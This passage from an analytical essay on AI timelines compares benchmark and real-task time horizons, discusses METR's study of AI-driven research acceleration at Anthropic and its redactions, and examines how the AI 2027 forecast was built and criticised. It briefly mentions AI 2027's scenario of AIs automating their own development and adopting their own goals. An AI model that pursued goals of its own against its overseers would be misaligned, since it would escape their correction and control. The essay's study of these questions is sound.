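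This flaw inflates scores, while the faulty tests that OpenAI found in its audit of SWE-bench Verified lower them. The same score can therefore understate how often a model fixes the bug and overstate how often it produces usable code. A rejected fix can still be useful if a maintainer can tidy it in a few minutes, but other fixes may have to be redone from scratch. To estimate how much work AI leaves for people, evaluators would need to time the repairs as well as count the rejections.

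### Research questions without an answer key

A bug fix has a definite end, but research often begins with a question that nobody knows how to answer. Forecasts of explosive progress assume that AI will handle such questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) object to both of the usual ways of testing whether it can. They argue that benchmarks use narrow tasks with checkable answers, and that blind peer review of AI-written papers, as in the workshop case that Chan and colleagues describe, relies on overstretched reviewers whose verdicts depend partly on chance.

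Kirgis and colleagues instead gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked each paper's authors to grade the results. The agents could not have seen the answers in training or found them online, and the graders had spent months on the questions. Both papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result.

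The team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs and explained the failures in an essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the experts, but soon dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never changed approach after that. They also ran AI reviews of their own drafts. These reviews raised many of the objections the experts later made, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. Both runs ended with hours left and more than half of the budget for model use unspent.

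The agents chose badly among possible directions; they did not run out of time or fail at a step that was too long for them. This matters for anyone who extends a time horizon to research projects, because choosing well is a separate skill, which Lifland and colleagues call research taste and have to model separately. But the evidence covers only two papers, and companies have released stronger models since. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach.

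### Sixteen minutes or nine hours

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published a more direct measure: how often AI agents succeeded at requests from the companies' own researchers. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group had needed at least one human intervention.

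The November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives the share of tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also depend on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It also notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes people have to correct.

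OpenAI's models do far better on its own tests than on real work. Towards AI's *GPT-5.5 Moves Codex Into Real Work* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal OpenAI benchmark of coding tasks that take people a median of 20 hours. Agents at OpenAI succeeded 13% of the time in March and 35% in October on real requests less than half that long.

The technology writer Ramez Naam focused on this gap in a November critique, *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He estimates that AI has an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes on real tasks at OpenAI. He reads a horizon of about 9 minutes for Google from a similar chart, which the company published for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon. By his estimate, benchmarks imply horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

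Those longer horizons come from a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the ECI, not from METR's measurements. The last 80% horizon on METR's chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. That is 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. The rest of the 33-fold gap depends on whether the projection for newer models is right.

OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check on the 16-minute figure. The check assumes that success falls with task length along the kind of logistic curve METR uses, and it treats each group of tasks as having a single length, 2.8 hours for the shorter group and 5.7 hours for the longer. The curve through the two October rates gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

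The exact match with Naam is partly luck. If agents had completed 30% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, the same calculation would give 36 minutes, and at 40% it would give 2 minutes. The result is so sensitive because the calculation extends a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. Naam also raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools, an adjustment this check leaves out.

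His adjustment narrows the gap, which weakens his own argument. Its proper size is hard to determine because OpenAI's September method already dropped tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may have removed some of the ambiguous requests. If 10% of the remaining requests were impossible, correcting both October rates would raise the 80% horizon in the rough check from 16 minutes to 26. Naam writes that the uncertainty does not change his overall conclusions much, and a correction of this size would leave most of a 33-fold gap.

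### What the two measures count

Part of the gap arises because METR and OpenAI measure different things:

| | METR's tests | OpenAI's internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Task length | Timed human attempts, or estimates for many long tasks | Estimates |
| Choice of tasks | METR selects them | Researchers decide what to hand over |
| Request | Written to be clear and possible | Can be ambiguous or impossible |
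| Success | Mostly marked by software | Judged by an AI classifier |

The choice of person used to measure task length may matter most. Kwa and colleagues timed people who knew the field but had no context for the particular task. Naam notes that an expert in the exact area might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know the project well, a task that counts as 16 minutes at OpenAI could count as 160 minutes on METR's scale. The gap would then shrink from 33-fold to about threefold for OpenAI and fourfold for Google. This is the most favourable case for the benchmarks, because it uses the top of Naam's range and assumes the person knows the project well, while OpenAI's September post refers only to "a human".

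Errors in the estimated task lengths also lower the 80% horizon. If some tasks in the short groups really take hours, agents will fail them, and short tasks will look harder than they are. This flattens the success curve, so it reaches 80% only at very short lengths. In the rough check, the 80% horizon is an eighth of the 50% horizon, while Kwa and colleagues found a quarter to a sixth. Comparing at 80% therefore makes the gap look wider than comparing at 50% would.

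Changes in what researchers delegate could bias the success rates in either direction. Researchers who learn what agents are good at will hand over more suitable tasks, and success rates will rise even if the models stay the same. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026) gives this as a possible reason for part of the improvement since March. But OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating more high-level work. If those requests are vaguer than earlier requests for tasks of the same length, the rates understate how much the models have improved.

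Despite these differences, the internal data are just as relevant to a claim about automating AI research, because ambiguous requests and missing context are part of the job. An AI researcher that could not cope with them would not replace a human one. The differences matter when someone combines a horizon from one measure with a growth rate from the other.

### Whether the gap is constant

Forecasters who rely on benchmarks can accept a large gap and still expect AI to automate research soon. If real horizons are a fixed fraction of test horizons, both double at the same pace, and the real one reaches any given level later by

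delay = doubling time × log₂(gap)

A 33-fold gap is five doublings. That delays the date by about 15 months if horizons double every 89 days, 20 months if they double every four months, and almost three years if they double every 207 days. Naam makes this point himself, noting that even a 100-fold difference is "only 7 doublings". He also credits the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own development, with warning that real tasks might lag behind benchmarks.

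He says the gap is growing. Between June and October, he writes, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks rose much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. If so, the delay is growing too, and adding a fixed number of months to a benchmark forecast won't correct it.

OpenAI's rates for March and October give a mixed answer. Fitting the same rough curve to each month produces these horizons:

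| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% success, horizons on real work grew almost as fast as those on tests, which doubled about every four months, so the gap barely widened. At 80%, real horizons hardly grew, as Naam says. Agents became much better at long tasks without becoming reliable on short ones. One possible explanation is that ambiguous requests and broken tools cause some failures that better models cannot prevent. Another is that the 80% estimates are too poor to show growth, since both estimates are far below the length of the shortest tasks used to calculate them.

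The two growth rates lead to very different dates. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, an 80% horizon that doubled every four months would reach a working month in late 2029, while one that doubled every 19 months would reach it around 2041. Two pairs of success rates are too little data to make either date a forecast, but a claim that AI will soon do research reliably depends on which rate is closer to the truth.

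A company could settle much of this with data it already has. It would draw a random sample of its researchers' past requests, including those that agents failed, and run each new model and several older ones on that sample. Using the same requests would remove the effect of changes in what researchers delegate. People inside and outside the company would also make timed attempts at the requests, which would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of human and how many requests nobody can complete. The researchers who made the requests would then grade the results without knowing which model or person produced them. Naam wants Anthropic to publish internal data as detailed as OpenAI's, which would show whether the pattern holds at a third company.

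If the gap is constant, horizons on the fixed requests will double as quickly as horizons on METR's tests, at both 50% and 80% success. The four months Naam relies on are too short to tell, because the test trend predicts only one doubling in that time, compared with three in a year. If test horizons grew eightfold over a year and real ones only doubled, the gap would have widened by a factor of four, which is hard to mistake for noise. METR would also need longer tasks to measure the test horizons instead of projecting them.

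## Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The shortest timelines assume that AI will speed up its own development. If it does, extrapolating from past progress gives dates that are too late, because progress will accelerate before AI reaches the milestone. The gap between AI's performance on tests and on real work would also matter less, since each doubling needed to close it would take less time than the one before.

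How much sooner AI reaches a milestone depends on whether the pace of progress rises once or keeps rising. Suppose the milestone is 60 points away on a capability index that has gained 15 points a year. AI would reach it in four years at that pace, or in just over two if the pace rose once, to 29 points a year. If the pace started at 29 and then doubled every year, AI would reach it in about 15 months. The 60 points are arbitrary, but 15 and 29 are roughly what METR measured at Anthropic before and after October 2025. A measured rise in pace supports the two-year estimate, but the 15-month estimate also requires evidence that faster research will keep making research faster.

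### When each gain brings a larger one

Suppose an improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement *f* times as large. That one produces another, *f* times as large again, and so on. If *f* is below 1, the improvements add up to

total = first improvement / (1 − *f*)

With *f* at 0.5, the feedback doubles the original improvement, and with *f* at 0.8 it multiplies it by five. In both cases, the follow-on improvements shrink toward zero. If *f* is exactly 1, each improvement leads to another of equal size, and if *f* is above 1, each leads to a larger one. Progress can then continue without extra money, staff or chips for as long as *f* stays at 1 or above.

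In the growth model used by Shah and colleagues and by Chan and colleagues, the ratio *r* plays this role for AI software. It is the number of times software quality eventually doubles when research effort doubles. Their estimates don't settle whether *r* is above 1. The model also assumes that AI does all the research. While people still choose the experiments, making the AI twice as good less than doubles research effort, so *f* is smaller than *r*.

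AI can therefore make research much faster while *f* stays well below 1. According to the summary in METR's *Notes*, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham and colleagues, models how AI may accelerate AI research and, as a separate question, whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. Naam estimated in September 2026 that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

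Even a loop that starts above 1 can weaken. AI research needs computing power to run experiments as well as people or AI systems to think of them. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the worry that computing power and thinking are complements, so more of one is of limited use without more of the other. If so, AI could supply far more thinking without speeding up research in proportion.

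Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, works through this case with a standard formula from economics. If *C* is research compute and *L* is thinking, each set to 1 today, then with equal weights

pace of progress = (½ × *C*^*ρ* + ½ × *L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

where a negative *ρ* means that the two are complements. Davidson's example sets *ρ* at −0.2 and holds compute fixed. Ten times as much thinking then makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it 6 times as fast. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could not raise the pace above about 30 times today's. Returns diminish all the way up. The first doubling of *L* raises the pace by 40%, while going from 100 to 200 raises it by only about 20%.

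A ceiling of 30 is still very high, since a year at that pace would bring as much software progress as 30 years do now. If the formula is right, the loop has a limit but could bring enormous change before reaching it. The ceiling also depends heavily on *ρ* and would be lower if *ρ* were further below zero.

Some steps in research may also be hard to automate. Jones and Tonetti model the economy as a chain of tasks in which the scarcest one limits output, even if machines do an infinite amount of everything else. Similarly, if half of a research project's time goes on steps that AI cannot speed up, the project can be at most twice as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. Benjamin Jones (2025) says that how far AI can accelerate a research field depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

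OpenAI wrote in its September post on research acceleration that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, and that compute may matter more as other limits ease.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed outside look at whether AI has begun to speed up AI research. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff examined the company's internal data. According to Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and of efficiency gains, headcount, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and documents on research that AI had done by itself. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic turned down a small number of requests and that METR described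 its "pipeline of information" as relatively narrow.

The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts the index's growth at about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since. METR estimates the ratio of the new rate to the old at 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By this measure, Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before.

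The interval does not cover every source of error. Only a few recent models provide much evidence of how difficult the hardest tests are. If the index overestimates that difficulty, the newest models' scores are too high. When METR recalculated the ratio under other assumptions about difficulty, it got values from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models around twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. This estimate covers only "well-specified tasks", which have clear goals and results that software or a language model can grade. Agents do much worse on vague requests, so doubling the pace of improvement on well-specified tasks need not mean that useful research ability improves twice as fast.

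METR listed reasons why it might overstate or understate the acceleration, and uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces them in German. METR might overstate the acceleration because AECI favours tasks that are easy to check, causes other than AI contributed, or Anthropic's earlier growth was unusually slow. METR might understate the acceleration because some growth rates had recently risen further, AI is taking over more research tasks, and AECI has sometimes grown less than the models' real-world effects.

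The acceleration is also hard to see from outside Anthropic. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at the company's public models can argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise kept the same pace. The case for a faster trend depends heavily on unreleased models, including three that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic's technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the speedup at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

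Mowshowitz writes that many on METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased the result, although its staff still disagreed about the evidence.

The interviews suggest how AI could speed up research without running it. One researcher told METR that some ideas used to take a day or two of programming before an experiment could start, and that AI's help made it worth trying more of them. Others had AI write code for experiments and monitor them. Some gave agents ten ideas at once to build and test. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists people, although METR saw signs that work done entirely by AI would soon play a larger role.

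METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. Such growth would have been enough to explain the speedup by itself. METR also looked at hiring, data and algorithms, but did not claim to have ruled them all out.

METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in data, algorithms, training compute or experiment compute that would stop progress in the next 12 months. This gives limited support for a continuing feedback loop, because METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it was not confident in its final assessment. *f* could also be below 1 even during a period without obvious obstacles.

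### From 1.9 to 1.7

METR concluded that the use of AI in research probably caused a majority of the current acceleration. It put the share at about 80%, but called this a guess. The 80% applies only to the increase over the old pace, so it should be multiplied by 0.9 rather than 1.9.

If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the increase is 0.9. AI's 80% share of that increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72. If AI and the other causes instead each multiply the pace, AI's factor is 1.9^0.8, or about 1.67, and the other causes' factor is 1.9^0.2, or about 1.14. Both results for AI round to 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues adopted for one of the methods behind their 2027 forecast.

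The choice of method hardly matters, but the uncertainty in the inputs does. With the additive method, the pace that AI would produce alone is:

| Total acceleration | If AI caused half of it | If AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1, the lowest under other difficulty assumptions | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| 1.5, the bottom of the 95% interval | 1.25 | 1.40 |
| 1.9, METR's estimate | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 2.8, the top of the interval | 1.90 | 2.44 |

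An author who uses 1.7 as though METR had measured it passes over a range from almost no effect to well over a doubling.

METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. If the total acceleration has stayed at 1.9, the other causes must have faded as AI's contribution grew. If they did not fade, the current pace must be above the average since October 2025, and 1.9 understates it. METR's remark that some growth rates have recently risen further fits the second possibility, but a year of index scores is too short to tell which is right. The difference matters to forecasters because a strong feedback loop would produce a pace that is still rising.

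### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public, and METR could state its overall conclusions and reveal whether they depended on removed material. Anthropic took out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The public version includes a table of what METR received and what it could show. In outline:

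| METR's finding | What readers can see |
|---|---|
| AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | The trend in scores, including unreleased models |
| Faster growth in training compute does not explain it | The conclusion, without the evidence for it |
| AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration | Part of the evidence |
| No major bottleneck is in sight for 12 months | The conclusion, without the analysis |

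According to 凤凰网, the AI Futures Project notes that only the first finding is backed by a public curve. Outsiders can measure the slope of that curve but cannot run the unreleased models to confirm the scores. Estimates of algorithmic progress and figures for important research inputs are missing. Both are needed to separate AI's effect from that of more staff, more experiments or a new training method.

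Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the matter. METR wrote that much of the removed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. But full publication would have let other people try different combinations. Readers currently have METR's judgement and a small part of the evidence behind it.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in his statement, which ETV Bharat carries in full. He argued that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster and so increase the risks METR worries about. The argument is plausible for details of training methods, but the redactions withhold evidence from the readers who most need to check the claimed speedup. McCandlish also wrote that Anthropic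 planned to publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks.

Anthropic's earlier public estimates were lower than METR's. Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and Mowshowitz gives its estimate as a speedup of at least 1.5 times. The rise from 1.5 to 1.7 to 1.9 within weeks should not be plotted as a trend of rapid acceleration, because at least the last step reflects added models as well as the passage of time.

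METR also reviewed both the public version of Anthropic's August risk report and a private one. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Both organisations leaned towards thinking that research at the time had not accelerated enough to cross a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, but METR thought it possible that it had. After the November report, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already.

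Naam describes the threshold as the point where AI doubles the company's pace of progress. On that reading, whether the company has reached it depends on how much of the acceleration AI caused. By METR's central figures, AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, just short of 2, and the upper end of METR's interval is well above 2.

### Other ways to get a doubling

Progress has nearly doubled its pace before, at a time when AI could do very little research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best score on its index to April 2024, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. Both roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning, in which companies train a model by rewarding successful attempts. Because a new training method can also produce a ratio of 1.9, that ratio alone is not evidence that AI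 is speeding up AI research. METR would have seen in Anthropic's internal data whether something similar happened in late 2025, but readers can't tell from the public version.

Naam proposes instead that catching up explains much of Anthropic's public record. A developer that starts behind can adopt methods its rivals have already shown to work, so its scores rise faster than the industry's until it draws level and loses that advantage. METR's own worry about unusually slow early growth also supports this explanation.

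The data only partly support this explanation. Epoch AI finds that the best score across all companies has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's earlier rate was similar, at about 15 AECI points a year. If the two indices use comparable units, Anthropic was keeping pace with the industry before it sped up, though it could still have started from a lower level. But Anthropic maintains AECI itself, and its points may not match Epoch's.

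The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano looked at what companies put into research. According to Naam, they found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and their analysis does not establish how much of the gain came from AI.

This need not contradict METR, which excluded only a faster increase in training compute. A company can also spend more on staff, data and the many small experiments that come before a large training run. Some of the extra money also goes to running AI agents. An economist might count that spending as a larger input, while METR would count the agents' work as AI's contribution, so METR's 80% and the spending explanation may partly overlap.

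The disagreement still matters for forecasts, because acceleration that depends on growing budgets will slow when budget growth slows, while acceleration that comes from better AI doing more research on the same budget can continue. Telling which is happening would require comparing the gains from each dollar of research spending before and after AI took on more of the work, and Anthropic withheld the input figures needed for that comparison.

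### OpenAI's smaller increase

OpenAI's published figures show much less acceleration on the same kind of index. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the models OpenAI tracks have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the Epoch index, which is 17% faster than Epoch's 14 points a year. Even if AI caused all of that increase, it would have made progress only 1.17 times as fast, well below the 1.7 times that METR's figures imply for Anthropic.

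The comparison is rough because Epoch's rate covers the best models from every company and begins almost a year earlier, so 17% does not measure how much OpenAI sped up. OpenAI also cautions that its models score higher on its version of the index than on the original, which would inflate the rate only if that advantage grew. Averaging from August 2025 could also hide a recent increase, since much of the growth in agent use came later. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that each researcher was running 5.7 eight-hour workdays of agent time per calendar day by October, 11 times as much as in May.

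A second measure from OpenAI points to a sharper acceleration with a different cause. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published figures for how well the company's models predict text and code they have not seen. Models learn this skill in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* explains that the score is the logarithm of a quantity called perplexity, and that lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI reports transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity at scores below 0.8.

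The score improved steeply in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, although it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. This is close to Imas and Garicano's explanation and far from METR's guess of 80% for Anthropic. The difference between the two companies may be real, but they may also assign credit by different rules. No outsider has examined OpenAI's records as METR examined Anthropic's.

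In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years apart, even though later stages of training made the models far more capable. Perplexity therefore misses at least half of what makes a model better. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of unseen text.

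Pachocki nevertheless expects feedback to become important soon. He says an upgrade to a model at about 0.76 led to a run of answers to long-standing mathematical questions, and suggests that "as soon as 2027" AI could bring a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining. The comparison assumes that AI will succeed with research ideas as it did with mathematical problems, but testing a new training method, unlike checking a proof, may require an expensive training run.

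OpenAI's staff credited people with the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. Researchers who worked on pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that Codex had identified key insights, and another said that his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Those working on later training stages and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These accounts are from memory, but they suggest that AI plays a small but growing part in choosing what to try, which it would need to do for AI-driven research to become self-sustaining.

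### Code, agent hours and staff estimates

Companies more often publish figures for how much AI they use than for how fast their research moves. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. With an 80% share, total output could be five times as high, if people write as much code as before, or unchanged, if AI writes what they would otherwise have written. The share therefore doesn't show how much faster research is moving, or whether the code made the next model better.

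The amount of code is slightly more informative. Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies an uplift above 2 for individual researchers from coding agents alone. He infers an uplift above 2 rather than 8 because the amount of code can grow much faster than its value. Such an uplift would not mean that Anthropic as a whole moves twice as fast, because researchers still wait for experiments.

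OpenAI is similarly cautious about its own figures. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that typical agent output for research staff had grown 124-fold since December, and that the company cautioned against treating more lines of code as more research progress. The number of experiments per active researcher is a better indicator, since experiments are closer to what improves a model. In August 2026, this number was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but OpenAI points out that its compute also grew a great deal over that period, which would have allowed more experiments anyway.

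Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, under human supervision. Benjamin Todd extrapolated this trend to Claude leading most of the research by mid-2027. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the measure depends partly on how Claude judges its own work. Even an accurate share wouldn't show that research is speeding up, because Claude could lead all of it without making it any faster.

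The 12-fold uplift reported by Anthropic's staff is the most dramatic figure and among the weakest. It came from informal Slack polls. METR considered the answers very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and because one person's productivity is different from a company's pace. Programmers in METR's 2025 trial had believed that AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. The 12-fold figure is about double what Anthropic's staff reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, but nobody knows whether respondents used the same standard both times.

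Even if a 12-fold uplift is real, progress could accelerate by much less. In Davidson's formula, 12 times as much thinking with fixed compute raises the pace of progress about threefold. If AI makes people 12 times as fast at half of their work and no faster at the rest, they finish all of it in 54% of the time, an overall uplift of 1.85.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, a question that is harder to answer carelessly. The median answers from 101 staff were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If the remaining 60% of a team with agents can match the full team without them, the agents make each person as productive as about 1.7 people. Staff who believed in a 12-fold uplift should have been willing to give up as much as 92% of their team. The question was hypothetical, people may dislike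 giving up teammates, and Anthropic's internal models may be more helpful than OpenAI's. Even so, the gap between 1.7 and 12 shows how much a survey's wording can affect its results.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a May 2026 review, METR criticised Anthropic's reliance on the survey, objecting to its small sample, coarse answer options and the framing of its questions. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. It agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

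METR also faulted the risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating all of it. By that autumn, Anthropic's staff had described this pattern to METR, saying that people still ran the research while AI helped them try more ideas. A survey only about whether a model can replace a researcher would miss such a change. METR recommended larger samples, finer answer options and different framing, along with other measures that could reveal an acceleration earlier.

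## How the AI 2027 forecast was built, attacked and revised

The AI Futures Project has published its forecasts, its models and many of its mistakes since April 2025, so outsiders can follow how new results changed its predicted dates. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the first of these publications, is a detailed story in which AI automates coding early in 2027, takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year.

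When they published AI 2027, the authors thought AGI would probably arrive after 2027. They had picked that year because it was their mode, the most likely year, but their medians were later. The mode can come before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Someone could give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still put three quarters of the probability after it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author and a former OpenAI employee, had a median of 2027 for AGI when the group began writing and 2028 by the time it published. The authors added a note about this in November 2025 to prevent misunderstandings.

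The scenario's details are even less likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals its AIs adopt, because any one specific outcome is improbable.

### From a time horizon to a superhuman coder

The numbers behind the story concern a milestone called the superhuman coder, an AI that does the work of a company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. The forecasters used two methods to date it and then adjusted both:

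1. **Extending the time horizon.** They started from METR's horizons for coding tasks and assumed a doubling time of about four and a half months. They also gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling would take less time than the last. The date depended on how long a horizon they thought a superhuman coder would need.
2. **Adding the gaps.** They estimated when AI would reach top scores on METR's research-engineering tests. They then added time for what the tests leave out, such as large codebases and work without quick feedback.
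3. **Speeding up research.** AI can help researchers before it can do all the coding, so the forecasters made progress accelerate as AI approached the milestone. This brought both dates forward.

They ran the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, which gave a range of dates.

The forecasters had formed their views and written most of the story before METR published its time-horizon chart. They said they released the model partly to justify the dates in the story. The model therefore shows what someone has to assume to get 2027, but the date did not originally come from it.

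### Doublings that keep getting shorter

Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The second takes 3.6 months, the third 3.24, and all of them together take

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

Infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon on a fixed date. More generally, if the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one is shorter than the one before by a fraction *s*, the first *n* doublings take (*d*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*) months, which approaches *d*/*s* as *n* grows.

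As an illustration, take a horizon of 15 minutes in April 2025:

| Target horizon | Doublings needed | If each takes 4 months | If each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 9.4 | May 2028 | May 2027 |
| One working year | 13.0 | July 2029 | September 2027 |
| 100 working years | 19.6 | October 2031 | February 2028 |
| Infinite | No finite number | Never | August 2028 |

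If the doubling time stays constant, requiring a superhuman coder to have a horizon of a century rather than a month delays its forecast arrival by more than three years. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the delay is about ten months.

The starting horizon matters even less. The formula for the date when the curve reaches infinity does not include it, so that date would still be August 2028 even if AI in April 2025 could only handle tasks a thousandth as long, about one second. The date when AI could handle tasks that take a working month would move from May 2027 to February 2028. With a constant doubling time, the same error would delay every date by 40 months.

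The date is much more sensitive to the rate of shrinkage. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the curve reaches infinity in December 2031. At 15%, it does so in June 2027. A short record isn't enough to tell these rates apart. Three doublings take 12 months at a constant pace and 10.8 months with 10% shrinkage, a difference of five weeks, while METR's margin of error for a single model can exceed a full doubling.

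A longer record helps a little. METR's 50% horizons doubled 11.7 times in the 74 months before April 2025. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, a curve extended backwards from a 4-month doubling needs 97 months for the same rise. That puts GPT-2's two-second horizon in 2017, two years before the model existed. A curve whose doubling time shrinks by 6.5% fits both ends of the record and reaches an infinite horizon in spring 2030. But a constant doubling time of 6.3 months also fits both ends, and with it the horizon never becomes infinite.

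There is a reasonable argument that doubling times will eventually shrink. An AI that could match people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so if anyone builds one, horizons must at some point have grown faster than any exponential. But the argument doesn't show when doubling times will start to shrink or how quickly, and the forecast date depends on both.

### titotal's critique and the reply

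In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Much of it concerned the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the last. titotal argued that the forecasters' reasons for this assumption were conceptually flawed and that their supposedly exponential alternative was not exponential. titotal also objected that the projections left out important variables, that the method of adding gaps was worse than simply extending the horizon trend, and that the forecasters had not justified their graphs.

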